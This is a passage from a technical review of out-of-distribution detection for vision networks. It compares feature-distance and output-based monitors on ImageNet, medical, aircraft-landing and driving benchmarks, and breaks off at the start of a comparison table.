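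The lead also varies with the kind of OOD image. On SwinV2-B, the encoder whose vector lengths Müller and Hein studied, energy accepted 13.9% of the plant photographs and Mahalanobis++ accepted 1.6%. The rates were 50.9% and 28.7% on Textures, and 38.3% and 31.3% on NINCO. On SSB-hard, energy did better, accepting 47.8% of the images to Mahalanobis++'s 62.0%. The two scores performed almost equally on SSB-hard in two other networks that Müller and Hein examined in detail. In these three networks, feature distance helped most with images that look very different from ImageNet's.

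The choice of network can affect detection more than the choice of score. FPR95 for Mahalanobis++ ranged from 17.7% on EVA02-L, a large transformer with extensive pre-training, to 52.5% on the weakest network. Softmax confidence on EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 27.0%, lower than that of Mahalanobis++ on 32 of the 44 networks.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared foundation encoders of the same size without retraining them. With nearest neighbours as the score, DINOv2 had an average FPR95 (lower is better) of 29.3% on four far-OOD datasets. An encoder trained on image-text pairs did worse, at 54.2%, even with the best of four scores. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four datasets, so training an encoder further on the normal data doesn't necessarily help a monitor.

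### The same score can fail on another network

Averages over 44 networks hide some complete failures. One network in Müller and Hein's comparison, ResNet50-supcon, learned its features by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes the others apart. With this network, the plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of OOD images, while random scores would have accepted about 95%. Normalising the features reduced this to 44.5%, but ASH, which reshapes the activations and then computes an output score, did slightly better at 40.6%.

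Output scores can fail just as badly. On an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same comparison, energy accepted 95.9% of OOD images and ReAct, the variant that caps large activations, accepted 99.4%, compared with 49.5% for plain Mahalanobis.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 and found nearly the opposite. On their far-OOD group, energy had an AUROC of 89.5% and ReAct 93.7%, against 74.3% for plain Mahalanobis. On the near-OOD group, energy scored 75.9% and ReAct 77.4%, while Mahalanobis scored 55.4%, not much better than guessing. Their network had the same architecture as Müller and Hein's but different weights, and it classified 76.2% of normal images correctly, against 80.9% for Müller and Hein's. A ranking of scores therefore applies only to the trained network it was measured on, and an engineer who retrains the network should test the monitor again.

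Yang and colleagues examined this sensitivity by testing five trained networks against eight OOD collections. Two were convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The other three, one convolutional network and two transformers, were trained on ImageNet. The table shows each score's lowest and highest average AUROC across the five networks.

| Score | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
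|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.4% | 85.0% |
| Energy | 77.2% | 84.0% |
| Maximum logit | 77.2% | 85.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.6% | 87.9% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 80.9% | 89.3% |
| ASH | 36.8% | 83.7% |
| CORE | 80.8% | 90.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that output scores are the most consistent group and that feature scores show the largest gap between convolutional networks and transformers. The table supports this for nearest neighbours and the plain Mahalanobis distance, but not for the normalised Mahalanobis distance, whose worst result was better than that of any output score. ASH varied more than any of the feature scores, so methods that only adjust features before computing the logits can also be sensitive to architecture.

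CORE, the paper's own method, had the highest average over the five settings, at 84.9% against 83.6% for normalised Mahalanobis. Its lead was largest on the convolutional network trained on ImageNet (86.7% against 82.5%) and smallest on one of the transformers (84.3% against 84.1%). A different combined score, the sum of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, beat both methods by several points on the two CIFAR-100 networks but scored only 71.2% on that transformer.

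### How much calibration data a feature score needs

Part of the variation came from the amount of stored data. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues stored about 1% of the training images for each score, roughly 13 per class, then repeated the test with 10% and 100%.

| Score and network | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, ViT-B | 44.8% | 37.0% | 77.8% |
| Nearest neighbour, Swin-B | 83.6% | 71.4% | 85.9% |
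| Nearest neighbour, ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis, ViT-B | 84.1% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| CORE, ViT-B | 84.3% | 85.1% | 85.1% |

On the two transformers, the nearest-neighbour score got worse when the stored set grew tenfold and recovered only with the full training set. The normalised Mahalanobis score changed by at most 1.4 points on any of the three networks. It pools all the stored images into class averages and one covariance matrix, whereas a nearest-neighbour distance depends on which individual images lie nearby.

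With the full training set, nearest neighbours averaged 81.1% over the three ImageNet networks. The maximum logit, which needs no stored images, averaged 82.6%, and normalised Mahalanobis averaged 86.3%. An engineer with only a few thousand images from a robot's own camera has good reason to try a pooled statistic, such as normalised Mahalanobis, first.

### Better output scores

Most comparisons unfairly favor feature scores by comparing recent ones with output scores from 2016 to 2020. GEN, a newer output score, closes much of the gap in Müller and Hein's table. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces another, LogitGap, which averages the differences between the largest logit and those ranked below it, ignoring the lowest-ranked logits because they add mostly noise. LogitGap sets the number of logits to keep using at most 100 normal images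 and artificial outliers made by blending and perturbing those images' features.

The paper tested LogitGap on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images. LogitGap's average FPR95 was 34.9%, against 37.2% for softmax confidence, 38.1% for plain Mahalanobis and 48.3% for energy. On average, then, LogitGap and softmax confidence, both output scores, beat Mahalanobis, a feature score. LogitGap accepted fewer images than Mahalanobis from the similar CIFAR-100 (49.2% against 52.8%) but more textures (33.0% against 27.9%).

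This comparison leaves out Mahalanobis++, the strongest feature score. On CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein found that normalising the features lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 52.5% to 44.1% over eight networks. A similar gain on CIFAR-10 would put it ahead of LogitGap, but the networks and the normal data differ, so the two results can't show which score is better.

The LogitGap paper used CLIP for its ImageNet experiments, which classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. LogitGap lowered the average FPR95 on three hard collections from 78.8% with softmax confidence to 74.9%. Almost all the methods it was compared with were output scores. The paper also gives a proof that LogitGap does at least as well as softmax confidence, but only when the softmax temperature (the number that divides the logits) is above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes.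 That threshold is 1,998 for ImageNet. Ordinary softmax uses a temperature of 1, so the case for LogitGap rests on the experiments.

### Medical images reverse the ranking

Few machines encounter anything like ImageNet's thousand varied classes. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 scores on medical images, using 14 datasets in three groups, each with its own classifier. The first classifier sorted cells on microscope slides of tumour tissue, the second recognised surgical instruments in video of gallbladder operations, and the third distinguished brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The table gives the average near-OOD AUROC for each kind of score.

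| What the scores read | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 66.1% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Features and outputs | 57.2% | 50.7% | 69.9% |
| Outputs | 55.8% | 49.5% | 52.1% |

Output scores did little better than guessing. This can happen when a classifier is more confident about unfamiliar images than normal ones. The surgical classifier's confidence averaged 79% when it labelled a normal image "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments from another dataset, which it had never seen. The output scores had an average AUROC of 33.7% on that dataset, which means they usually ranked the unfamiliar instruments as more normal than the familiar ones.

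The top score in the study, Mahalanobis distance combined over many layers, averaged a near-OOD AUROC of 96.1%. That figure is too favourable because the method learned its layer weights from validation images that included OOD examples. Without this method, the averages for feature scores fall to 60.9%, 65.4% and 90.6%, which are still higher than those for output scores in all three groups.

A method's rank on natural images was a poor predictor of its rank on the medical images. On Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD ImageNet test, the many-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 49.7%, the lowest of all the methods that work on an already trained network. ASH scored highest on that test, at 78.2%, but only 57.6% on the medical images. ViM came closest to working well on both, with 72.1% on ImageNet and 80.7% on the medical images.

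Some of the reversal comes from what the medical tests count as OOD. The many-layer distance almost perfectly separated tissue images from a different scanner, hospital and species from in-distribution images. It did much worse on a set from the same scanner and hospital where only the tumour type differed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that it mainly detects covariate shift, which shows up in the early layers as changes in edges and colours.

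They also suggest that feature scores suit medical images because these images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep the normal features in compact clusters. Pixel values in the slides and the surgical video had a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet. A robot that works in one building and recognizes a dozen kinds of object may be closer to the medical case than to ImageNet. The results call for caution, though, because the normal test sets had only 181 to 427 images, and the classifiers were far from perfect even on normal data, which probably hurt the output scores.

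### Unfamiliar images that closely resemble known classes

Most OOD collections differ from ImageNet in how people found and photographed their subjects, and a detector can use those differences without recognising anything unfamiliar. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) removed them by taking their OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators checked each of these using reverse image search, a description from a language model, and the classes that the image most resembled. They kept 655 images in which they could name an object outside ImageNet's list, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 showed a known class after all, and 980 remained unclear.

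Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 detectors on eight networks. Even the best detector for each network had an FPR95 between 64.4% and 80.2%, so every combination accepted most of the unfamiliar images. The best detector for EVA02-L accepted 16.9% of the unfamiliar images on NINCO and 65.0% on the new set.

A Mahalanobis variant was the best detector on six of the eight networks, but the margin was small. The best Mahalanobis variant averaged 2.7 points better than the best output score on the same network, with a range from 2.2 points worse to 6.4 points better. With 655 images, sampling error can move a single FPR95 figure by almost four points in either direction. Comparisons between two detectors are somewhat more precise because both score the same images, but the smaller gaps are still weak evidence that one detector is better.

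The choice of variant mattered much more. On DINOv3-7B, a very large foundation encoder, plain Mahalanobis accepted 93.0% of the images, while the relative, normalised version accepted 64.4%, the lowest figure for any of the eight networks.

The lower floor of 51% in the paper's abstract comes from vision-language models, which, like CLIP, compare an image with written names. The eight networks above are supervised classifiers with a fixed output for each ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models. With only the 1,000 ImageNet names to compare against, the best of these accepted 71.8% of the unfamiliar images. The researchers then used a language model to generate 20 close relatives of every class and added about 19,600 of these names as wrong answers. They counted an image as OOD if it matched the added names better than the ImageNet names. With this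 change, the best model, SigLIP2-g, accepted about 51% of the unfamiliar images.

When the added names were the correct ones for the 655 images, the same model accepted only 6.0% of them. No real monitor could have that list, but the result shows that the encoder's features already distinguished nearly all of the unfamiliar objects from the known classes. The detector had no advance information about which differences would matter. The improvement from about 72% to 51%, which came from giving the model more possible answers, was much larger than the improvement from switching between output and feature scores on the supervised networks.

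### Mislabelled test images

Many images in OOD collections contain objects that the classifier knows, and a monitor is penalized for correctly accepting them. If such images make up a fifth of a collection, a perfect monitor accepts about 95% of them, as it does other normal images, so its FPR95 is about 19% instead of 0. A monitor that reacts to photographic style may reject more of these images and appear better.

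To build NINCO, researchers drew 400 images from each of 11 popular OOD collections and removed every image that contained an ImageNet object. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that 383 of the 400 plant photographs remained, but only 208 images from SSB-hard and 153 from Places, a collection of scenes. The check thus removed nearly half the sample from SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD collections in OpenOOD.

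Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full collections with the cleaned samples, using EVA02-L and the best of the 21 detectors each time. Average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, and the best detector changed on seven of the 11 collections. None of the five pure output scores came first on any full collection, but energy or GEN came first on three of the cleaned samples, including SSB-hard. Contamination may therefore have made output scores look worse than they are.

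However, each cleaned sample contains only 151 to 383 images, so chance probably explains some of the changes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled all 2,715 cleaned images, Mahalanobis++ came first. Müller and Hein also found that normalising helped more on NINCO, whose makers had checked every image, than on the five OpenOOD collections, with average gains of 10.9 and 7.6 points respectively. Cleaner data therefore strengthen the case for the normalised distance over the plain one, but leave its lead over the best output scores less certain.

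The normal images contain errors too. Other benchmarks count the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k as normal because they come from ImageNet's validation set, where they make up 1.3% of the images. A perfect monitor would reject them all, and those rejections would make up about a quarter of the 5% of false alarms that the FPR95 threshold allows.

The choice of which images count as normal affects every score more than these errors do. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test after adding corrupted images, artistic renderings and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the normal set. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. A method that trains the classifier on groups of related classes had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

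## When do feature distances miss novelty or flag harmless change?

Every kind of detector in these benchmarks accepted many unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues argue that better formulas won't fix this, because feature distances measure how atypical the features are and output scores measure uncertainty about the label, not whether an image comes from a new distribution. Either score can be low for an unfamiliar image and high for an ordinary one.

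What an engineer wants is the probability that an image x is OOD. If a share π of all images are OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(OOD | x) / P(normal | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(x | OOD) / p(x | normal)]

Training data can only be used to estimate p(x | normal), the density of normal images. A density score ranks images by this density alone, as if all images were equally likely under the OOD distribution.

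Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single Gaussian feature x, which has variance 1 and a mean of 0 for normal images and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The log of the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the normal density is 2x − 2, so x is the best possible score, with an AUROC of 0.92. The distance from the training mean, |x|, reaches only 0.86 because it also gives high scores to normal images with large negative values. If the unfamiliar images had a mean of −2 instead, the AUROC of |x| would still be 0.86, but that of x would fall to 0.08. Distance is therefore safer when we don't know which way the features will move, but it is less accurate than a score chosen for the right direction.

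### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of its test images correctly. They then showed it dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

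Three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four ImageNet classifiers on three OOD collections: plants, textures and *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), a hand-checked set of images of new kinds of object. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both normal and OOD images, then tested it on unseen images. No real monitor has such training data. Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder collections. They call these errors irreducible because the features of the two groups overlap, but that term is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier or one reading earlier layers might separate more of the images.

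At least in the two vision transformers, most of the error came instead from irrelevant directions in the feature space. The features did distinguish the unfamiliar images, but the Mahalanobis distance also counted these directions, which obscured the difference. When Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the combined normal and OOD features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. They used whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the best detection.

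Including irrelevant features can make a distance much worse at detecting novelty. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features, and unfamiliar images shift just one of them, by the same two standard deviations as before. A monitor that tracked only that feature would still have an AUROC of 0.92. The squared distance over all 1,000 features would have an AUROC of about 0.53, because random variation in the other 999 obscures the shift.

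The useful directions also depended on the kind of unfamiliar image. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same network worse at detecting textures and plants. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only normal images, but on the transformers they did about as well as the plain distance or worse.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in document, text and image classifiers. He switched off parts of each network at random and recorded how its features responded. A linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples could use these responses to distinguish OOD inputs from normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 across 19 settings. No detector fitted only to normal data closed the gap. For one newsgroup topic, the trained classifier scored 0.88 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

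A detector can also seem to miss novelty when the test wrongly labels familiar data as OOD. In Balachandran's study, one test counted office memos as OOD, although both the network's training data and the detector's normal data included memos. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555. When Balachandran removed the memos from training and refitted everything, the AUROC rose to 0.937.

Output scores also have the first problem, because the network computes its logits from the same overlapping features. They can also mistake ambiguity for novelty. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, which lowers the network's confidence in any one label. Li and colleagues found that output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. For photographs of striped patterns, an unfamiliar category, the networks' confidence was as high as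 for normal images, so output scores did no better than chance.

### Training a network to keep what it would discard

One response is to make the network learn features that its labels don't require. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, tried this on classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. When every training image is a satellite photograph, recognising that fact doesn't help a classifier tell forest from river, so training doesn't encourage the network to preserve it. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under an idealised training objective, the features keep no information about the kind of image. Real networks keep some of this information. In 38 of 40 training runs by Yang, Kar and colleagues, images from other domains still produced stronger activation than normal images along feature directions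 that the classes didn't use.

Their method, teacher-guided training, strengthens those directions. The teacher is a frozen copy of DINOv2, whose broad training gives it features for many kinds of image. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's feature vector u, subtracts the average ū, and removes the directions that separate the classes:

r = (I − P)(u − ū)

P projects onto the directions spanned by the teacher's class averages. What remains, r, describes style, texture and other variation within classes. A small extra layer g then tries to predict r from the student network's own features h, and training minimises

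loss = classification loss + λ[1 − cos(g(h), r)]

This loss can be small only if the student's features carry the extra information. The engineer discards the teacher and the extra layer after training, so the method adds no computation at deployment.

Yang, Kar and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, including satellite images, microscope slides, food, rocks and household waste. The table gives average results for the Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50. As in OpenOOD, FPR95 here is the share of normal images the monitor rejects.

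| OOD images | Ordinary training | Teacher-guided training | Teacher's features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another domain | 25.6% | 13.9% | 1.1% |
| New classes in the same domain | 70.1% | 59.1% | 81.2% |

The first row shows a real improvement, but on an easy task, since the images from other domains included handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays. A satellite-image monitor that rejects 14% of its normal images to catch these isn't ready for use. The second row is closer to the case of a robot meeting an unknown object in its usual surroundings. In that test the monitor still rejected well over half of the normal images, and Yang, Kar and colleagues call the problem "largely unsolved". The teacher did worst on this test because its features don't concentrate on the differences between classes.

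The method also needs a student that differs from its teacher. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, FPR95 for other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. The frozen teacher, a DINOv2 network of the same size, reached 1.1%, so fine-tuning on one domain had evidently removed much of what made the encoder a good detector.

### Broader training and other repairs

Another option is to start from an encoder trained on far more varied images, which should have learned more distinctions. This helps, but the gains come slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, up to the largest version of DINOv2. Even with that version, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect, and the best practical detector did considerably worse than the oracle. The largest DINOv2, scored by softmax confidence, accepted 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution, compared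 with 77% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.

Some of the detection gains from broad pre-training may come from prior exposure to the test images. Li and colleagues plotted detection against accuracy for 54 networks and found a sudden jump in detection among the most accurate ones. Those networks had pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Such exposure helps a robot if the pre-training data included the objects it meets. But an engineer can infer little from these gains about objects that are absent from the pre-training data and unknown to the encoder's makers.

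A monitor can also use features from an earlier layer. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) argues that the layers of an object detector that serve only its known classes need not preserve the information that distinguishes unknown objects. It therefore recommends the last layer before these, which is deep enough to describe objects but not yet specialised. A monitor there still can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded.

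Training a network on examples of unfamiliar images can make it worse at recognising familiar objects when conditions change. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outliers. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. A car trained this way might detect more unfamiliar objects but also misread more foggy streets. They also added an "anything else" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples, to a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

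### Unusual images that the network handles well

A monitor can also raise a needless alarm about an image that really is unusual. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, which judges a monitor by whether it rejects the network's mistakes, gives an example. An image classifier was 93.7% accurate on its normal test images. Brightening the images in three steps lowered its accuracy to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the images were visibly different from the training images, but a monitor that rejected them all would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one.

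Alarms on harmless changes stop a network that is still working. Errors on ordinary images are more dangerous, because even a perfect novelty detector would miss all of them.

The study measured this danger by simulating a perfect OOD detector in 54 tests, running two networks on each of 27 sets of new classes, altered images or adversarial inputs. In most of the new-class tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share in the altered-image and adversarial tests.

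The 7% figure depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network mislabels 7% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect novelty detector catches about 93% of the errors. If one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, which is more realistic for a robot on its usual route, the detector catches about 13%. Nearly all the remaining errors occur on images that look normal.

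No feature score can fully remove the false alarms either. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of networks that make predictions from tables of data, proves that no monitor that uses only features can match harm perfectly. It separates novelty from harm by applying two changes of matched size to an artificial dataset with two classes. Rotating the boundary between the classes makes the network's answers wrong, but sliding the inputs along the boundary does not. The points (2, 0) and (2, 2) in the two-feature example differ by such a harmless slide. The study's own detector was designed to respond only to harmful change, but it still raised false alarms on several real datasets.

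Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should react to fog. Li and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to expect a network's confidence to drop because of noise or a new camera, since engineers deliberately design networks to ignore both. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), however, some covariate shifts are artefacts severe enough to make the task impossible, and discarding the prediction is then the right response.

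### Catching new classes and catching mistakes

*ImageNet-OOD* tests whether detectors that find new classes also find a model's mistakes. Its unfamiliar objects come from ImageNet-21K, which was assembled in the same way as the standard ImageNet, to avoid the differences in photographic style that other collections introduce. The dataset excludes any class that contains or belongs to a known class. It also excludes all living things, because their categories overlap in confusing ways. After 26 hours of manual checking, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

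They then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and scored each detector on two tasks. For new-class detection, the detector had to separate ImageNet-OOD images from ordinary ImageNet images. For failure detection, it had to separate images the network classified correctly from all the others, including ordinary images the network got wrong. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the detectors.

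| Score | New classes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 55.0% |

Softmax confidence, the oldest score, was the best at catching failures, and no other score beat it by as much as one point at detecting new classes. These two goals can conflict. The maximum logit ranked the unfamiliar images almost exactly as softmax confidence did, and its small lead in new-class detection came from treating more of the *misclassified* ordinary images as normal. That is correct for detecting new classes, but a safety monitor should flag those images.

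The detectors also reacted more to style than to content. Every detector tended to rate sketches of known classes as more unusual than photographs of new ones. This tendency was weakest for softmax confidence (an AUROC of 46.4%, where 50% would mean no tendency either way) and strongest for nearest neighbours (26.3%). When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still labelled it correctly, with 98% confidence. ViM had rated the original photograph as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but it rated the zoomed version as more normal than only 61.6% of them. Softmax confidence still rated the zoomed version as more normal than 95.3%.

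These results are evidence against using feature distances to detect failures, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. All 13 networks were convolutional, and the study predates Mahalanobis++, which fixes a distance measure that often fails on such networks. The fix would probably help with new classes, but it doesn't address the other problem, which is that a network can label a zoomed-in ostrich correctly even though the image's features are unusual.

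### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested novelty and failure monitors together on their runway-finding system, which draws a box around the runway. They separate three kinds of monitor by the threat each addresses:

- An *operating-domain monitor* checks whether the aircraft is in the conditions the system was designed for. In the experiment it compared position and attitude, which GPS and motion sensors could supply in flight, with a permitted landing cone. The aircraft had to be within three nautical miles of the runway and rolling no more than ten degrees, for example.
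- An *out-of-distribution monitor* compares simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images, as described earlier.
- An *out-of-model-scope monitor* looks for signs that the network itself has gone wrong. This one read the values in the layer just before the output, grouped those from correct training detections into clusters, and drew the smallest box around each cluster. It rejected any detection whose values fell outside every box.

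The three checks ran in sequence, so an image had to pass each one. The detector was a small, fast network trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, with another five runways for validation. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its box too loosely or reported a runway that wasn't there.

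The network made errors on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns below are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
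| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors complement one another, since all three together caught 48% of the errors. However, they rejected 41% of the images to do so. Among images rejected by the first two monitors, the error rate was barely above the roughly 20% expected from rejecting images at random (last column). Only the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected images that were much more likely than average to be errors. The operating-domain monitor also serves to keep the system within its approved limits, whether or not it would have failed outside them.

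The second experiment degraded the same images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. In the heaviest fog, the network was still correct on 71% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95% of these foggy images, catching nearly every error but also discarding nearly every correct result. The out-of-model-scope monitor rejected far fewer correct results but caught only about a quarter of the errors.

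The out-of-model-scope monitor did worse under heavy noise. The network failed on 82% of the noisy images, and the monitor caught about one failure in seventeen, probably because it examines only the boxes the network proposes. When noise hides the runway completely, there may be no boxes to examine. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image at that noise level, which was nearly correct. But under moderate frosted blur, it missed 33 of the 39 errors in every hundred images.

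Dario and colleagues conclude that a simple image check should filter out obvious degradation first, and that the network's internal signals should handle subtler cases. They acknowledge that the false alarms are too frequent for a safety-critical system. Their experiment provides little evidence about encoder features, because the out-of-model-scope monitor read values from the end of the network, so this report counts it as an output monitor.

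*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses encoder features but checks them for content instead of measuring distance. The researchers broke the features of a runway-locating network into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in four differently rendered sets of runway images, and as style if it was concentrated in one or two. They then trained a simple classifier to learn which patterns indicate that the network has detected the content needed to locate the runway. Using only 34 patterns, 78% of them classed as content, the classifier separated usable from unusable images with an AUROC of 0.96.

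Choosing the directions in advance avoids the problem of irrelevant directions. The researchers could do this because they knew what failure to look for: every unusable image was a crop that left out the runway. In principle, such a monitor should not raise an alarm in light fog while the runway's edges remain visible, but the experiment didn't test that, or any failure in which the runway was in view.

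### Novelty and failure side by side

A novelty monitor should raise an alarm for everything in the top row of this table, and a failure monitor for everything in the right-hand column, so they agree on only two of the four cells.

| | The network handles it | The network fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel input** | A runway in heavy fog that the detector still locates. A novelty alarm stops a working system. | A dog shown to the network that knows only airplanes, cats and trucks. Both monitors should object, but the dog's features look like a cat's. |
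| **Familiar input** | An ordinary photograph of an ostrich, labelled correctly. Neither monitor should react. | An unaltered test photograph of a frog that the classifier mislabels. Even a perfect novelty monitor accepts it. |

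## Should the monitor read the agent's own encoder or a second one?

A monitor that reads the agent's own encoder uses the features behind the agent's decisions, which the agent already computes. But training may have removed the differences between new and familiar images from those features. For example, a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs the features of cats. A separate foundation encoder, trained on a much more varied collection of images, is more likely to keep those differences. However, it has to process every image separately, and its features contain no information about which images the agent handles badly.

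A second encoder also makes the monitor partly independent of the agent's network. Dario and colleagues point out that monitors tied to a network's internals are sensitive to the same disturbances as the network, so noise that corrupts the agent's features can also corrupt the monitor's evidence. A carmaker may also need a second encoder if it buys its perception software from a supplier and has no access to the internals.

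### Foundation encoders on street scenes

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, by Keser, Orhan and colleagues, tests the second option. Cityscapes supplied the normal data. Each monitor modelled the features of the training images, then had to tell the validation images from altered or unfamiliar scenes. The study compared 19 encoders from four families:

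- CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions.
- DINO, which learned from ImageNet without using the labels.
- DINOv2, its successor, which learned in a similar way from a much larger collection.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names. The study used only its image encoder, a type of transformer called Swin.

The researchers modelled the features using five methods: average cosine similarity to all the training images, similarity to the average training feature, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around most of the training features), a Gaussian mixture, and a normalising flow.

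Lost and Found, one of the test collections, shows real obstacles such as traffic cones and lost cargo on German roads. Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog to Cityscapes images. To test real weather, the researchers used ACDC, with its own clear-weather images as the normal data so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising a different camera. The table gives FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images accepted, for five of the encoders with a normalising flow.

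| Encoder | Obstacles | Light added fog | Heavy added fog | Real fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50x64 | 37% | 67% | 21% | 4% | 23% | 22% | 3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 34% | 48% | 10% | 7% | 16% | 25% | 5% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 59% | 52% | 9% | 35% | 27% | 58% | 34% |
| DINOv2, ViT-G/14 | 46% | 83% | 54% | 46% | 31% | 58% | 28% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 16% | 36% | 0% | 8% | 2% | 35% | 4% |

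Grounding DINO did best on obstacles, night and added fog, but it still accepted more than a third of the lightly fogged images, and every other combination accepted at least as many. It also accepted 35% of the rain images. Most of these show wet roads after rain, and the same monitor flagged every image with simulated drops on the lens.

DINOv2 was weak at detecting fog, although it had been the strongest encoder in the ImageNet comparison by Zhao and colleagues. Its training data included both Cityscapes and ACDC, but that exposure didn't help it here. Its features may change little when the weather does, which would help with recognising a car in fog but make the fog itself harder to detect.

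The density model mattered as much as the encoder. On Cityscapes images with artificially inserted objects, Grounding DINO's FPR95 was 83% with average similarity, 58% with a Gaussian mixture and 2% with a flow. On Lost and Found, CLIP's largest ResNet did better with average similarity (24%) than with the flow (37%). An engineer therefore has to choose the encoder and density model together. The best pairing in the study came from 95 candidates compared on the test images, so its figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

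Indian street scenes were much easier to detect. They differ from German ones in both content and appearance, and monitors that paired CLIP, DINOv2 or Grounding DINO with a flow accepted almost none of them.

### The comparison with output scores

Keser and colleagues also tested established scores on DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 encoder trained on Cityscapes. The table gives the AUROC for some of these scores and for density models on separate encoders. GradNorm uses the network's activations and gradients.

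| Score | Encoder | Obstacles | Inserted objects | Heavy added fog | Drops on lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
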